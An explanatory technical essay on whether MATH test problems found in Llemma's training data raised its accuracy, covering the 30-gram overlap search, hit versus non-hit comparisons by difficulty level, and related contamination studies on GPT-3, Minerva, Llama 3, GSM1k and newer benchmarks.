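# The Llemma contamination check: did MATH test problems in the training data raise accuracy?

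## How the Llemma authors searched their training data and what they found

Benchmark contamination is the presence of test material in a language model's training data, which can raise the model's score without making it better at the subject. In 2023 the developers of Llemma, an open language model for mathematics, searched their training data for contamination. They found about 7% of the test problems in MATH, a widely used benchmark of competition mathematics. They then compared the model's accuracy on those problems with its accuracy on other problems of the same difficulty and saw no clear difference.

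### What contamination does to a score

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Its developers collect a corpus, a very large body of documents, and adjust the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make those documents as probable as possible. Welleck, a co-author of Llemma, states this goal in the January 2024 talk *LLEMMA* as finding the parameters θ that maximize the sum of log p_θ(y) over every text y in the corpus. In practice, the model learns to predict each token, which is a word or a piece of one, from the tokens before it. Llemma is a base model, which means it has had only this training and no practice at following instructions or at reasoning.

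That goal doesn't distinguish between a page that teaches a general method and a page that happens to contain the answer to a test question. Training on either can make the right answer more probable. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) explains how test questions get into corpora. Benchmark authors publish their test sets on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers' web crawlers collect them, and they often build the test sets from material that was already public.

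When test problems appear in the training data, a benchmark score is ambiguous. A model may answer correctly by working the problem out or by memorization, which means reproducing an answer from its training data, and the grader marks both as correct. *Soft contamination* (2026) calls such a score "only a biased estimate" of how the model would do on problems unlike those in its training data. The Llemma authors tried to measure the size of this bias, which is harder to guess than its direction.

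Their test case was MATH, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). It has 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects, rated for difficulty from Level 1 (easiest) to Level 5, and 5,000 of the problems form the test set. According to *CITER* (2025), the sources include the American contests AMC 10, AMC 12 and AIME, and every problem has a worked solution. *Findings of MEGA* (2025) cites a small trial on 20 of the problems in which a computer science PhD student scored 40% and an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist scored 90%.

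The grader checks only the final answer, often a single number or fraction, against the reference answer. A model could therefore get credit for a problem that leaked into its training data by recalling that answer, even if it couldn't reproduce any of the solution.

### Llemma and its corpus

Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023, *LLEMMA*) built Llemma by continuing to train Code Llama, a family of models that Meta had trained on general text and then on program code. They used their own mathematical corpus, Proof-Pile-2, which holds 55 billion tokens: 29 billion from scientific papers, 15 billion from mathematical web pages (OpenWebMath) and 11 billion from mathematical code (AlgebraicStack). They trained Llemma in two sizes, a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens and a 34-billion-parameter model on 50 billion.

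The extra training helped a lot. On MATH, the larger model scored 25.0%, against 12.2% for the Code Llama model of the same size, and the smaller one went from 4.5% to 18.0%. The contamination question is whether test problems in the training data contributed to gains like these. Mathematical web pages are well suited to teaching a model mathematics, but they are also likely to contain competition problems with people's answers underneath.

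Llemma was unusually well suited to this check because its authors released the training corpus along with the models. Google released neither the weights nor the training data for Minerva, the nearest comparable model at the time, so outsiders could not have repeated the check on it.

### The search

The search used plain text matching, and Welleck and Paster (2023) published the program for it in *Overlap*. The program takes a test sequence, either a problem statement or its reference solution, and breaks it into 30-grams, which are runs of 30 consecutive words or tokens. A 50-word statement contains 21 such runs, one starting at each of its first 21 words. The program then looks for each run in the documents of the corpus. A problem or solution is a hit if it shares at least one run with any document, and a non-hit otherwise.

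The authors searched OpenWebMath and AlgebraicStack in this way (the scientific papers, and whatever Code Llama had learned from earlier, stayed outside the search).

The choice of 30 tokens is a compromise between false alarms and missed copies. The authors give examples of false alarms from shorter runs. With runs of 10, a MATH solution about rotating a vector matched a web page on computer graphics only because both contained the standard rotation matrix. With runs of 20, a problem about drawing a number from 1 to 100 and getting a perfect square matched one about getting a divisor of 50. Longer runs avoid most such matches but miss reworded copies, so the authors call their count a lower bound. A problem shorter than 30 tokens cannot be a hit, which may partly explain why so few of the easiest problems were hits.

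They ran the search on the test sets of MATH and of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The counts were as follows.

| Test set | Part of the corpus | Problems with a hit | Documents | Solutions with a hit | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | OpenWebMath | 348 | 717 | 34 | 46 |
| MATH | AlgebraicStack | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| GSM8K | OpenWebMath | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GSM8K | AlgebraicStack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

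Azerbayev and colleagues found matches in the training data for 348 of the 5,000 MATH test problems, or 7%. They also found matches for 34 solutions, which they report as 0.6%, though 34 of 5,000 is closer to 0.7%. GSM8K problems were almost entirely absent, so any conclusion about leaked problems from Llemma has to be based on MATH. Almost all the matches were in web pages, with about two matching pages for every matching problem in a collection of 6.3 million documents.

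The authors found 370 test examples with a hit on the problem, the solution or both. The counts above imply that only 12 to 16 of them had a hit on both. For nearly all of the 370, then, the search had matched the text of the question but not that of the official solution. A repeat search with 20-grams gave similar findings, with some false positives.

### What was on the matching pages

A page that contains a MATH problem may not contain its answer. To see what the model could have learned from these pages, the authors read 100 randomly chosen matches, each pairing a MATH problem with an OpenWebMath page.

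In 41 of the 100 cases, the page had no solution, only a list of problems, a discussion that reached no answer, or hints. In 49 cases, the page had a different solution from the reference but the same answer. Some of these solutions used another method, some left out details, and some were forum threads in which the answer came up. In 9 cases, the answer was missing or wrong, and in one case the page had the reference solution itself. None of the 100 cases involved a different problem, so matching at this length was precise.

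Half of the sampled pages, in other words, gave the model a correct answer to the test question. That is a much more serious kind of contamination than a stray problem list, and since MATH grades only the final answer, the unofficial solutions leak as much of what counts as the official one would. (The sample was of matches and not of problems. A problem that appears on several pages has several chances to have its answer on one of them, so the share of hit problems with an answer somewhere in the corpus could be higher than half.)

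A page of this kind might do little for a model, as one example shows. A MATH problem describes a triangle with sides along the line y = (2/3)x + 5, the x-axis and the line x = k, and asks for the sum of all integer values of k that keep the area below 20. OpenWebMath contains a forum thread from February 2018 with the problem word for word, a full solution and the correct answer, −120. Llemma's 7-billion-parameter model had that thread in its training corpus but answered 10. It took the base of the triangle to be k, which is wrong because the line meets the x-axis at −7.5, not at zero.

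### Accuracy on hits and non-hits

A single failure proves little, so the authors split the 34-billion-parameter model's results on the whole test set by difficulty level, then by whether the example was a hit. The first four columns below come from the paper. The last two columns and the bottom row are calculated from the published figures.

| MATH level | Hits | Accuracy on hits | Accuracy on non-hits | Hits answered correctly | Expected at the non-hit accuracy |
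|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 11 | 72.73% | 61.50% | 8 | 6.77 |
| Level 2 | 28 | 35.71% | 40.18% | 10 | 11.25 |
| Level 3 | 56 | 30.36% | 26.88% | 17 | 15.05 |
| Level 4 | 94 | 14.89% | 16.61% | 14 | 15.61 |
| Level 5 | 181 | 6.08% | 6.39% | 11 | 11.57 |
| All | 370 | 16.22% | – | 60 | 60.25 |

The model was more accurate on hits than on other problems at Levels 1 and 3, and less accurate on them at Levels 2, 4 and 5. The largest gap, 11 percentage points at Level 1, amounts to about one extra correct answer, because that level has only 11 hits. At Level 5, which has almost half of the hits, the two accuracies differ by a third of a percentage point.

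Accuracy has to be compared within each difficulty level because the hits skew toward hard problems. Of the 370 hits, 181 are from Level 5, where the model gets about one problem in sixteen right whether or not the problem is a hit, and only 11 are from Level 1, where it gets most of them right. As a result, the model answered only 60 of the hits correctly, or 16%, compared with 25.0% on the whole test. Comparing those two percentages without separating the levels would wrongly suggest that having a problem in the training data made the model much worse at it.

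If being a hit made no difference, the model would be expected to answer hits as accurately as non-hits of the same difficulty level. That would mean 61.50% of the 11 Level 1 hits, or 6.77 correct answers, and 6.39% of the 181 Level 5 hits, or 11.57. Across all five levels, the expected total is 60.25, and the model answered 60 correctly, though with only 370 hits the margin of error is not small. Raw accuracy could also mislead in the opposite direction, showing a large benefit from contamination where there was none, if most of the leaked problems in another corpus were easy.

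The same table shows the most that these hits could have raised the model's score. The model correctly answered 60 of the problems with hits, or 1.2% of the 5,000 test problems. Even if it had memorized all 60 answers and could not have solved those problems otherwise, its score without them would have been about 23.8% instead of 25.0%, still nearly twice that of Code Llama. This estimate covers only problems that the search found.

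The authors repeated the comparison with 20-grams and with the 7-billion-parameter model, and report similar findings. They also searched the training data for 30-grams from Llemma's own solutions to MATH problems, since text copied from web pages should produce long matches. They found 13 overlaps, which came from familiar number sequences, such as the Fibonacci sequence, and one polynomial factorization. In one overlap, Llemma had written out the integers from 1 to 100, which matched the numbered references in an article on medicinal plants in Morocco. This is good evidence against word-for-word copying of solutions, but weaker evidence against memorization, because a model that remembered only a final answer and wrote its own steps would produce no matching 30-gram.

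These figures barely changed between versions of the work. The 2023 workshop paper gives the same 7% and 0.6% and describes the same reading of 100 matches, but it lists the size of Proof-Pile-2 as 53 billion tokens, while the full-length paper lists 55 billion. Welleck's slides from January 2024 show the same hit counts by level as the table above. Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) then published *Llemma* at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

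### Two ways of stating the result

The wording did change in the full-length paper, where the authors write that they see "no clear relationship" between hits and accuracy across the levels. They conclude that overlap with the training data did not guarantee a correct answer from memory, and they say the observations deserve further study.

The research group EleutherAI makes a stronger claim in its post announcing the model, writing that Llemma, "surprisingly", "doesn't perform any better" on MATH problems contained in its training set. Welleck's slides repeat the sentence almost unchanged. This is a fair description of the 370 hits, on which Llemma gave 60 correct answers against an expected 60.25. But the search could not establish that the other problems were absent from the training set. A non-hit is a problem for which the program found no shared 30-gram, and some non-hits may well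 be in the corpus in other words, or in the parts that nobody searched. The comparison is therefore between problems known to be in the data and problems that may or may not be.

EleutherAI's post also describes the search as one for MATH reference solutions, but few of the matches included one. Only about 35 of the 370 examples had a hit on the solution, and of the 100 matches that the authors read, only one had the reference solution on the page. The matching pages mostly contained the question, with a correct answer from someone on the internet about half the time. The result therefore doesn't show that a model gains nothing from training on the official solutions.

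## The view that leaked problems inflate mathematics scores little

Llemma correctly answered 60 of the problems with hits in its training data, compared with the 60.25 expected from its accuracy on other problems. A simple explanation is that training on a web page that contains a competition problem barely helps a model solve that problem later. Several other developers have reached similar conclusions about their own models, mostly without discussing Llemma.

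The claim applies to incidental exposure, where a web crawler happens to collect some pages that contain test problems. It doesn't apply to a developer who trains on the whole test set many times, or to experiments in which researchers planted test problems on purpose.

### Why a leaked problem might help so little

Leaked problems are rare in training data. In Llemma's case, about one web page in 8,800 matched a MATH problem. The larger model trained on fewer tokens than the corpus holds, so it saw a typical page only once or twice. Each page shifts the model's parameters slightly, and then millions of other pages shift them again. The remaining effect may make the right text a little more probable without making it the most probable.

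Many of the pages also give the problem without a solution. This was true of 41 of the 100 matches examined for the Llemma paper. Memorizing a problem's statement helps a model very little, because the test supplies the statement anyway.

The length of a solution may also limit how much a leaked problem helps. A model normally writes out its working before it gives an answer, and it predicts each token from everything before it. By the time it reaches the answer, it is continuing its own derivation, which may look nothing like the forum thread it trained on. In the triangle example, Llemma put the base in the wrong place, and its wrong answer followed from that. On a multiple-choice question, by contrast, the model only has to pick one of a few short options, and a faint memory could be enough to determine its choice.

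This reasoning has a weakness, because a model can get credit on MATH by recalling only the final answer, and the problem statement is a strong cue for that answer. Experiments are needed to show whether models do recall it.

### Early checks, 2020 to 2023

OpenAI ran the oldest of these checks on GPT-3 in 2020, and later developers borrowed its method. OpenAI had tried to delete test material from the training data, but a bug left some of it in, and training the model again would have cost too much. Its staff therefore labeled a test item "dirty" if it shared a 13-gram with the training data and "clean" if it didn't, and compared the score on the clean items with the score on the whole benchmark. On a quarter of the benchmarks, more than half of the items were dirty, but most scores hardly changed when the dirty items were excluded.

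Comparing clean items with the whole benchmark makes any effect look smaller than it is. If a share *f* of the items is dirty, then

score on all items − score on clean items = *f* × (accuracy on dirty items − accuracy on clean items).

On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 29% of the items were dirty, and removing them lowered the score by 3 percentage points. That implies GPT-3 was about 10 points more accurate on the dirty items. OpenAI's staff suspected that those items were easier, since a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar fall.

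They suggested that the changes elsewhere were small either because the search had flagged too much or because contamination has little effect. There was some evidence for each. On three reading-comprehension benchmarks, the search flagged over 90% of the items, but in every case they inspected, the training data contained only the passage, not the question and answer. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, much of the contamination was real, yet the clean score was within half a point of the full one. They also acknowledged that the clean items might happen to be easier, which would hide a real benefit from memorization. None of this involved competition mathematics, because MATH didn't exist yet.

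*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) describes three tests for memorization of MATH problems in the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's Minerva. In the first, the developers took the 100 problems that the model had answered correctly with the most agreement among its sampled solutions, reasoning that these were the most likely to be memorized. They scored passages from the model's web data for overlap with each problem and read the 250 closest. Many came from homework-help sites, but none contained any of the 100 problems.

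For the second test, the researchers rewrote 20 problems that the model had solved, changing either the wording or the numbers. The model showed no clear tendency to do better on the originals. For the third, they compared the model's solutions with the official ones. On 160 of the 5,000 test problems, at least one of 256 attempts closely matched the official text, usually where the solution was short. Accuracy stayed about the same when they discarded the solutions that most resembled the official ones.

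The developers concluded that there was little evidence of memorization. However, the first test is better evidence of whether leaked problems were present than of what effect they have. It also covered only 100 problems, and problems on which a model gives consistent answers are probably easy, while almost half of Llemma's hits were at Level 5. Changing the numbers tests recall better, because a remembered answer is then wrong, but 20 problems can reveal only a large effect.

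A model that recalled an answer and made up the steps would often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Minerva's developers read the model's solutions to 100 random MATH problems and estimated that about 8% of its correct answers rested on incomplete or wrong reasoning. For Level 5 problems the estimate was 30%, though it was based on few cases. Errors that happen to cancel out can also produce a correct answer, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on answer recall than to a measurement of it.

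Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, thought it likely that some MATH problems were in their training data. They had filtered one part of the data for MATH problems but could not strongly guarantee that none remained, because rephrased problems posted online are hard to detect. Their generator, a version of GPT-4, wrote many solutions to each problem, and a second model scored every step and picked the best solution. Together the two models solved 78.2% of a sample of 500 MATH problems.

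"Let's Verify Step by Step" argues that contamination mattered little, partly because its scoring model regularly found correct solutions to problems that the generator solved in only a few percent of its attempts. The paper takes such a low success rate as a sign that the generator had never seen those problems. But Llemma solved only 6% of the 181 Level 5 problems in its training data, so a low success rate doesn't rule out exposure. It does show that any exposure didn't let the model reliably recall the answer, which is what matters for the score.

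The other argument came from recent exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, all published after OpenAI had assembled the pretraining data. The step-scoring method got 72.9% on these exams, against 61.3% for taking the generator's most common answer, so its advantage held up on questions that couldn't have leaked. But the exams weren't matched to MATH in difficulty, so the gap between 72.9% and the method's 78.2% on MATH doesn't show whether leaked problems inflated the MATH score. Lightman and colleagues accepted that contamination might have slightly raised it.

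### Llama 3 and the contrast between benchmarks

Meta's 2024 analysis of Llama 3 put MATH alongside benchmarks where contamination seemed to matter a great deal. Its researchers counted an item as contaminated if a large enough share of its tokens fell within 8-grams that also occur in the training data. For each benchmark, they chose the required share that gave the largest significant gain. The estimated gain is the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on its clean part, as with GPT-3.

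| Benchmark | Items counted as contaminated | Estimated gain, 8B model | 70B model | 405B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1% | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| PiQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |

In HellaSwag, a model chooses which of several endings best continues a short description. By the formula above, the largest model was about 17 points more accurate on contaminated HellaSwag items than on clean ones, and about 15 points more accurate on contaminated PiQA items. PiQA is also multiple choice, so the contrast with mathematics fits the idea that a faint memory can help a model choose an answer but isn't enough to help it complete a derivation.

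The MATH row is weaker evidence than it looks because only 1% of the items were contaminated. The estimated gain could not have exceeded one point even if the model had answered every contaminated problem correctly and every other problem wrongly. Meta's researchers also tried looser thresholds, which flagged many more MATH problems, and still saw no gain. They concluded that either contamination doesn't help on MATH or the method needs longer n-grams. The second possibility is serious because unrelated problems can share an eight-word phrase like "What is the sum of all positive integers", and such false matches would dilute a real effect.

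GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, is more informative because 41% of its items counted as contaminated. The implied difference in accuracy is close to zero for the two smaller models and about 3 points for the largest.

The high figures need caution too. For BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the analysis flagged 95% of the items and estimated a gain of 41 points for the largest model. The few clean items may have been unusually hard, which seems more likely than contamination roughly doubling the score. A similar difference in difficulty may explain part of the gains on PiQA and HellaSwag.

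### New problems in place of a search

These overlap checks depend on finding the leaked items. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, avoided the search by commissioning new problems. Human writers, working without language models, produced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K. If a model's GSM8K score comes partly from having seen the test, the model should do worse on GSM1k.

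The comparison works only if GSM8K and GSM1k are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues matched them on the estimated number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two older models, trained only on data from before GSM8K came out, scored about the same on both.

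The final version of the paper reports drops of up to 8 percentage points. These are some of the results:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2% | 44.8% | 5.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.7% | 80.6% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
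| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

The Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of 2024 lost almost none. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubted that the company had protected only its largest model from contamination. They thought it more likely that a strong enough model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them. Even Phi-2, which dropped 6 points, solved half of the new problems.

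Results for individual models are noisy. With a different prompt, Llama 3 8B's drop on the new problems shrank from 5.4 points to 1.3, and DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL went from scoring 3.1 points higher on them to 6.4 points lower. Still, Meta used its overlap method to estimate a gain of 0.0 on GSM8K for a later Llama 3 model of the same size, so new problems may reveal inflation that a text search doesn't.

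A drop on GSM1k can also have causes other than leaked test problems. Zhang and colleagues measured how much probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, as a sign of whether the model had trained on it. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest, at 0.36. Math-Shepherd assigned it a fairly low probability and had one of the largest drops. Developers can inflate a score without a leak, for instance by training on problems written to resemble the benchmark or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it.

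Llemma was an exception in the other direction. It assigned high probability to the GSM8K text, but its accuracy was almost as high on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues cite it as support for the view that a small amount of contamination need not inflate a score. This is one of the few direct comments on the Llemma check by other researchers, but it concerns GSM8K, where the Llemma search had found only two problems, too few to move the score noticeably. The GSM1k results don't show whether the 348 problems from MATH raised accuracy.

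On grade-school problems, newer models show even less sign of recall. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test of 100 problem templates, each in ten versions with different numbers. A remembered answer doesn't help once the numbers change. The post concludes that the best models no longer have the weaknesses researchers saw in mid-2024 models. However, problems this easy reveal little about competition mathematics.

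### Harder benchmarks, 2025 and 2026

Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MATHCONSTRUCT*, tested for contamination on olympiad-level problems that ask for a mathematical object, such as a matrix with certain properties. They had GPT-4o reword the problems and compared 12 models' scores on the two versions. Only o1-mini did noticeably better on the original wording, by 4.0 points with a margin of error of 3.6. However, 12 independent tests at that confidence level have an almost one in two chance of producing at least one false alarm, and after correcting for this, the researchers no longer counted the gap as significant.

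Rewording a problem can expose a model that depends on the exact text, but not one that has memorized the idea behind a solution, since that idea works equally well for the reworded problem. The test also left out o1 and o3-mini, the two strongest models in the study. The problems already differed from their published originals, so there was less to recall even before the rewording.

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, tested a different skill, judging whether a proof is correct. A model that had seen the official solution in training might judge better, so they simulated the worst case by giving the model that solution. Across eight models, accuracy changed by −2.7 to +4.7 points, and they found no significant gains. Knowing the solution evidently does little to help a model find the mistake in someone else's proof. This result doesn't carry over to MATH,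 where a model given the official solution could copy the answer. They also report a small experiment on writing proofs in which contamination mattered less than difficulty, but they don't rule out an effect.

Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, reworded 272 university-level proof problems and then had an AI research agent search the web for solutions. The agent found solutions for 88 problems and none for 126, and the researchers set aside the other 58 as unclear. Comparing scores on the first two groups tests the effect of leaked problems only indirectly, because a solution can be online without being in a model's training data. The groups may also differ in difficulty, since problems with public solutions are probably more standard, and a model might find them easier even if it had never seen them.

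## The view that checks of this kind miss the inflation

When an overlap check finds no effect, either leaked problems don't raise accuracy or the check can't detect the increase. Four reasons to suspect the second are that the search misses reworded copies, part of the training data wasn't searched, hits and non-hits may differ in difficulty, and 370 hits is a small sample. Most of the evidence comes from other models and corpora, so it shows that such a check can miss inflation but doesn't establish that the Llemma check did.

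### Reworded copies

The number of leaked problems that a search finds depends heavily on the matching rule. *MATHPILE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) searched OpenWebMath, the web pages that Llemma trained on, but counted a match only when a whole line of a page was identical to a line of the test set. This search found at least 195 occurrences of MATH questions, many of them repeats, whereas the 30-gram search found 348 problems in 717 documents. The line test misses a question that shares its line with a label like "Problem 12", even though the question may contain a matching 30-gram. However, it can catch questions too short to contain a 30-gram.

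The amount of overlap also depends on the corpus. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) searched the training data of OLMo 2, a fully open model, for a run of words from the middle of each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of the MATH test set. Runs of 15 words turned up for 53% of the problems long enough to have one, and runs of 25 words for 35%. In general web text the figures were 8% and 7%, so most of the exposure came from data chosen for mathematics. A newer corpus can evidently contain far more of the test than the 7% found in Llemma's.

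None of these rules detects a thorough rewording. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model reword each test question, rejected any version that an overlap search could still detect, and fine-tuned models (trained them further) on the rest. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose from 28.7% to 95.3%, close to the 100% it reached after training on the test itself.

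Reworded test problems also get into training data by accident. Yang and colleagues searched for them using embeddings, which compare texts by meaning, and then had GPT-4 judge the closest pairs. They found rewordings of 79 MATH test problems (1.6%) in MATH's own training set and of 769 (15.4%) in MathInstruct, a collection of practice problems for fine-tuning. For example, one test problem asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and a training problem asks how many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11. That test problem is too short for a 30-gram search to find even an exact copy.

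The best reply to the fine-tuning result is that those models trained on the test far more heavily than Llemma trained on a typical web page. They saw little besides the reworded test, and for one of the other benchmarks the researchers report 16 passes through the reworded version. The experiment shows that rewording preserves most of the benefit of heavy training on a test, but it doesn't measure how much a single forum thread helps.

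### Gains that spread to other problems

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, raise a more serious problem for any comparison of hits with non-hits. They count a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. They used embedding search and language models as judges to look for these duplicates in Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, covering all of its fine-tuning data and 1% of its pretraining data.

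They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, and for 76% of the problems in their CodeForces test set, which comes from programming competitions. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. Even rare mistakes by the judge could raise the 76% figure, because a problem counts if the judge accepts any one of a hundred or more candidates. To limit this, a second, stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs.

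The researchers then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's problems and tested it on the original problems from both halves. MuSR consists of murder mysteries, and ZebraLogic consists of logic-grid puzzles.

| Benchmark | Training data | Accuracy before | After, on the duplicated half | After, on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
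| MuSR | Semantic duplicates (most altered) | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by more than 20 points on both the leaked problems and the others. Someone who only compared the two groups, as Llemma did, would have seen a gap of less than one point and concluded that the leak had no effect. Any gain that both groups share cancels out of the comparison. The effect of leaking exact copies of MBPP problems would have shown up in this comparison, because it left a gap of 14 points.

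In a further experiment with a lower dose, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem, and they mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate per problem. After ten passes, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unduplicated half than the same models did after training on clean data. The researchers call this rate realistic, but it is less realistic for MuSR. They found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data they searched, and because they duplicated 125 problems at once, 5% of the training examples were MuSR-style mysteries.

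They conclude that growing training corpora contain more and more material equivalent to the tests, so AI models' rising scores partly reflect that growth rather than better general reasoning. They call the gains shallow because scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat, but they also warn against treating progress as illusory.

The evidence that the gains are shallow is weaker than the evidence that they exist. Olmo 3 scored near chance on the benchmark related to MuSR, so we can learn little from a flat score there. The benchmark paired with ZebraLogic tests science questions, while ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles. Training on MBPP duplicates raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%. Since those are different problems, the improvement may be learning. But fine-tuning on texts that were similar to the test items without duplicating them produced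 no such gains, so general familiarity with the topic can't explain the improvement.

They didn't test MATH, and Llemma's other results suggest that much of its improvement was real. Azerbayev and colleagues also gave the model 32 mathematics questions from the May 2023 SAT, which took place after the cutoff date of nearly all of Proof-Pile-2. The larger Llemma model got 23 right, against 13 for the Code Llama model of the same size. The test was small, but leaked copies can't easily explain the difference. On GSM8K, where the search had found only two problems, accuracy rose from 29.6% to 51.5%. Llemma may still have gained something extra on MATH, and comparing hits with non-hits couldn't reveal that gain if it applied equally to both.

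### Training data outside the search

The non-hits may also include problems that Llemma saw word for word in data that nobody searched. Llemma trained on scientific papers, web pages and code in the ratio 2:4:1. The web pages and code, which were searched, supplied about 68% of the training tokens. The papers, which were not searched, supplied about 27%, and the last 5% was general text and code from outside Proof-Pile-2. Llemma was also built on Code Llama, which had already trained on 500 billion tokens of code in addition to the Llama 2 training data. Meta has not disclosed the Llama 2 data.

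Exposure among the non-hits would shrink the measured effect. Suppose that seeing a problem in training raises accuracy on it by *g* points, and that the model had seen every hit and a share *u* of the non-hits. Then

measured gap = *g* × (1 − *u*).

If the model had seen a fifth of the non-hits, a true effect of 10 points would appear as 8. The effect would be completely hidden only if the model had seen nearly all of them.

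That seems unlikely for the scientific papers. Wang and colleagues built a corpus in which papers make up 88% of the tokens, and their exact-line search found only 23 MATH questions in it, none with an answer. Those came mainly from textbooks, web pages and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The data behind Llama 2 and Code Llama is harder to rule out because outsiders can't inspect it. But the larger Code Llama model scored only 12.2% on MATH, so anything it had memorized can't have raised its score much by itself.

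### Differences in difficulty

Even with a perfect search, hits and non-hits might differ in difficulty. Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024), in *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, showed how this can mislead in a simple setting. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 700 addition problems and held back 300 others. They tested it on all the problems in seven wordings, from "Find the sum of" to "Perform an addition operation on the numerical values".

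Accuracy depended on both the length of the numbers and the wording of the problem. At four of the ten lengths, the model did better on unseen problems in some wordings than on seen problems in others. A difference in difficulty can therefore hide the effect of contamination, or look like contamination where there is none.

Comparing Llemma's accuracy within each MATH level only partly solves this problem. Each level still covers a range of difficulty, and the comparison doesn't adjust for subject or length. Because of the 30-token minimum, the shortest problems are mostly in the non-hit group. If longer problems tend to be harder within a level, the hits were harder than the non-hits, which could have hidden a real gain from exposure.

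The bias could also run the other way. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates, perhaps because standard exercises appear in more places. If the same is true of MATH, the hits were easier than the non-hits, and the comparison overstated any benefit. Difficulty could explain the Llemma result only if it roughly cancelled a real gain, which is possible but would be something of a coincidence.

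A better control would be to run Code Llama on the same hits and non-hits. Differences in difficulty should affect both models, so if Llemma's advantage over Code Llama were larger on the hits than on the non-hits, that would suggest the extra training data had raised its accuracy on the hits. Both models and the search program are public.

### The margin of error

The published accuracies by level allow a rough estimate of how large an effect the comparison could have missed by chance. If each hit is treated as an independent trial whose probability of success, *p*, is the non-hit accuracy at its level, the variance of the number of correct answers is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the 370 hits, which is about 44. The standard deviation is then about 6.6, and a 95% margin is roughly twice that, or 13 correct answers. Allowing for uncertainty in the non-hit accuracies brings the margin closer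 to 14.

Llemma's 60 correct answers, against an expected 60.25, are therefore compatible with a true effect anywhere from about 14 fewer correct answers to 13 more. Across 370 hits, that is a little under 4 percentage points in either direction.

The effect on individual problems could be larger. Only about half of the matching pages that the authors read gave the right answer. If a page has to contain the answer to help, and half of the hits had such a page, the check could have missed a gain of about 7 points on those problems. That would be a big improvement, since the model answered only 16% of the hits correctly.

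Thirteen extra correct answers out of 5,000 would account for only about 0.3 percentage points of the model's 25.0% benchmark score. So the detected hits almost certainly contributed almost nothing to the total, even though the small sample leaves real doubt about whether the model recalled some answers. The 0.3-point limit doesn't cover reworded copies, leaks in unsearched data, or gains that spread to other problems.

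### Judging an overlap rule by its effect

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* that badly chosen overlap rules led many developers to underestimate the effect of contamination. Their method, ConTAM, evaluates a rule by whether the items it flags show a gain in model performance.

Each rule gives every test item an overlap score from 0 to 1. As Meta did for Llama 3, the researchers try different cutoffs for contamination and keep the one with the clearest estimated gain, here the largest gain relative to its standard error.

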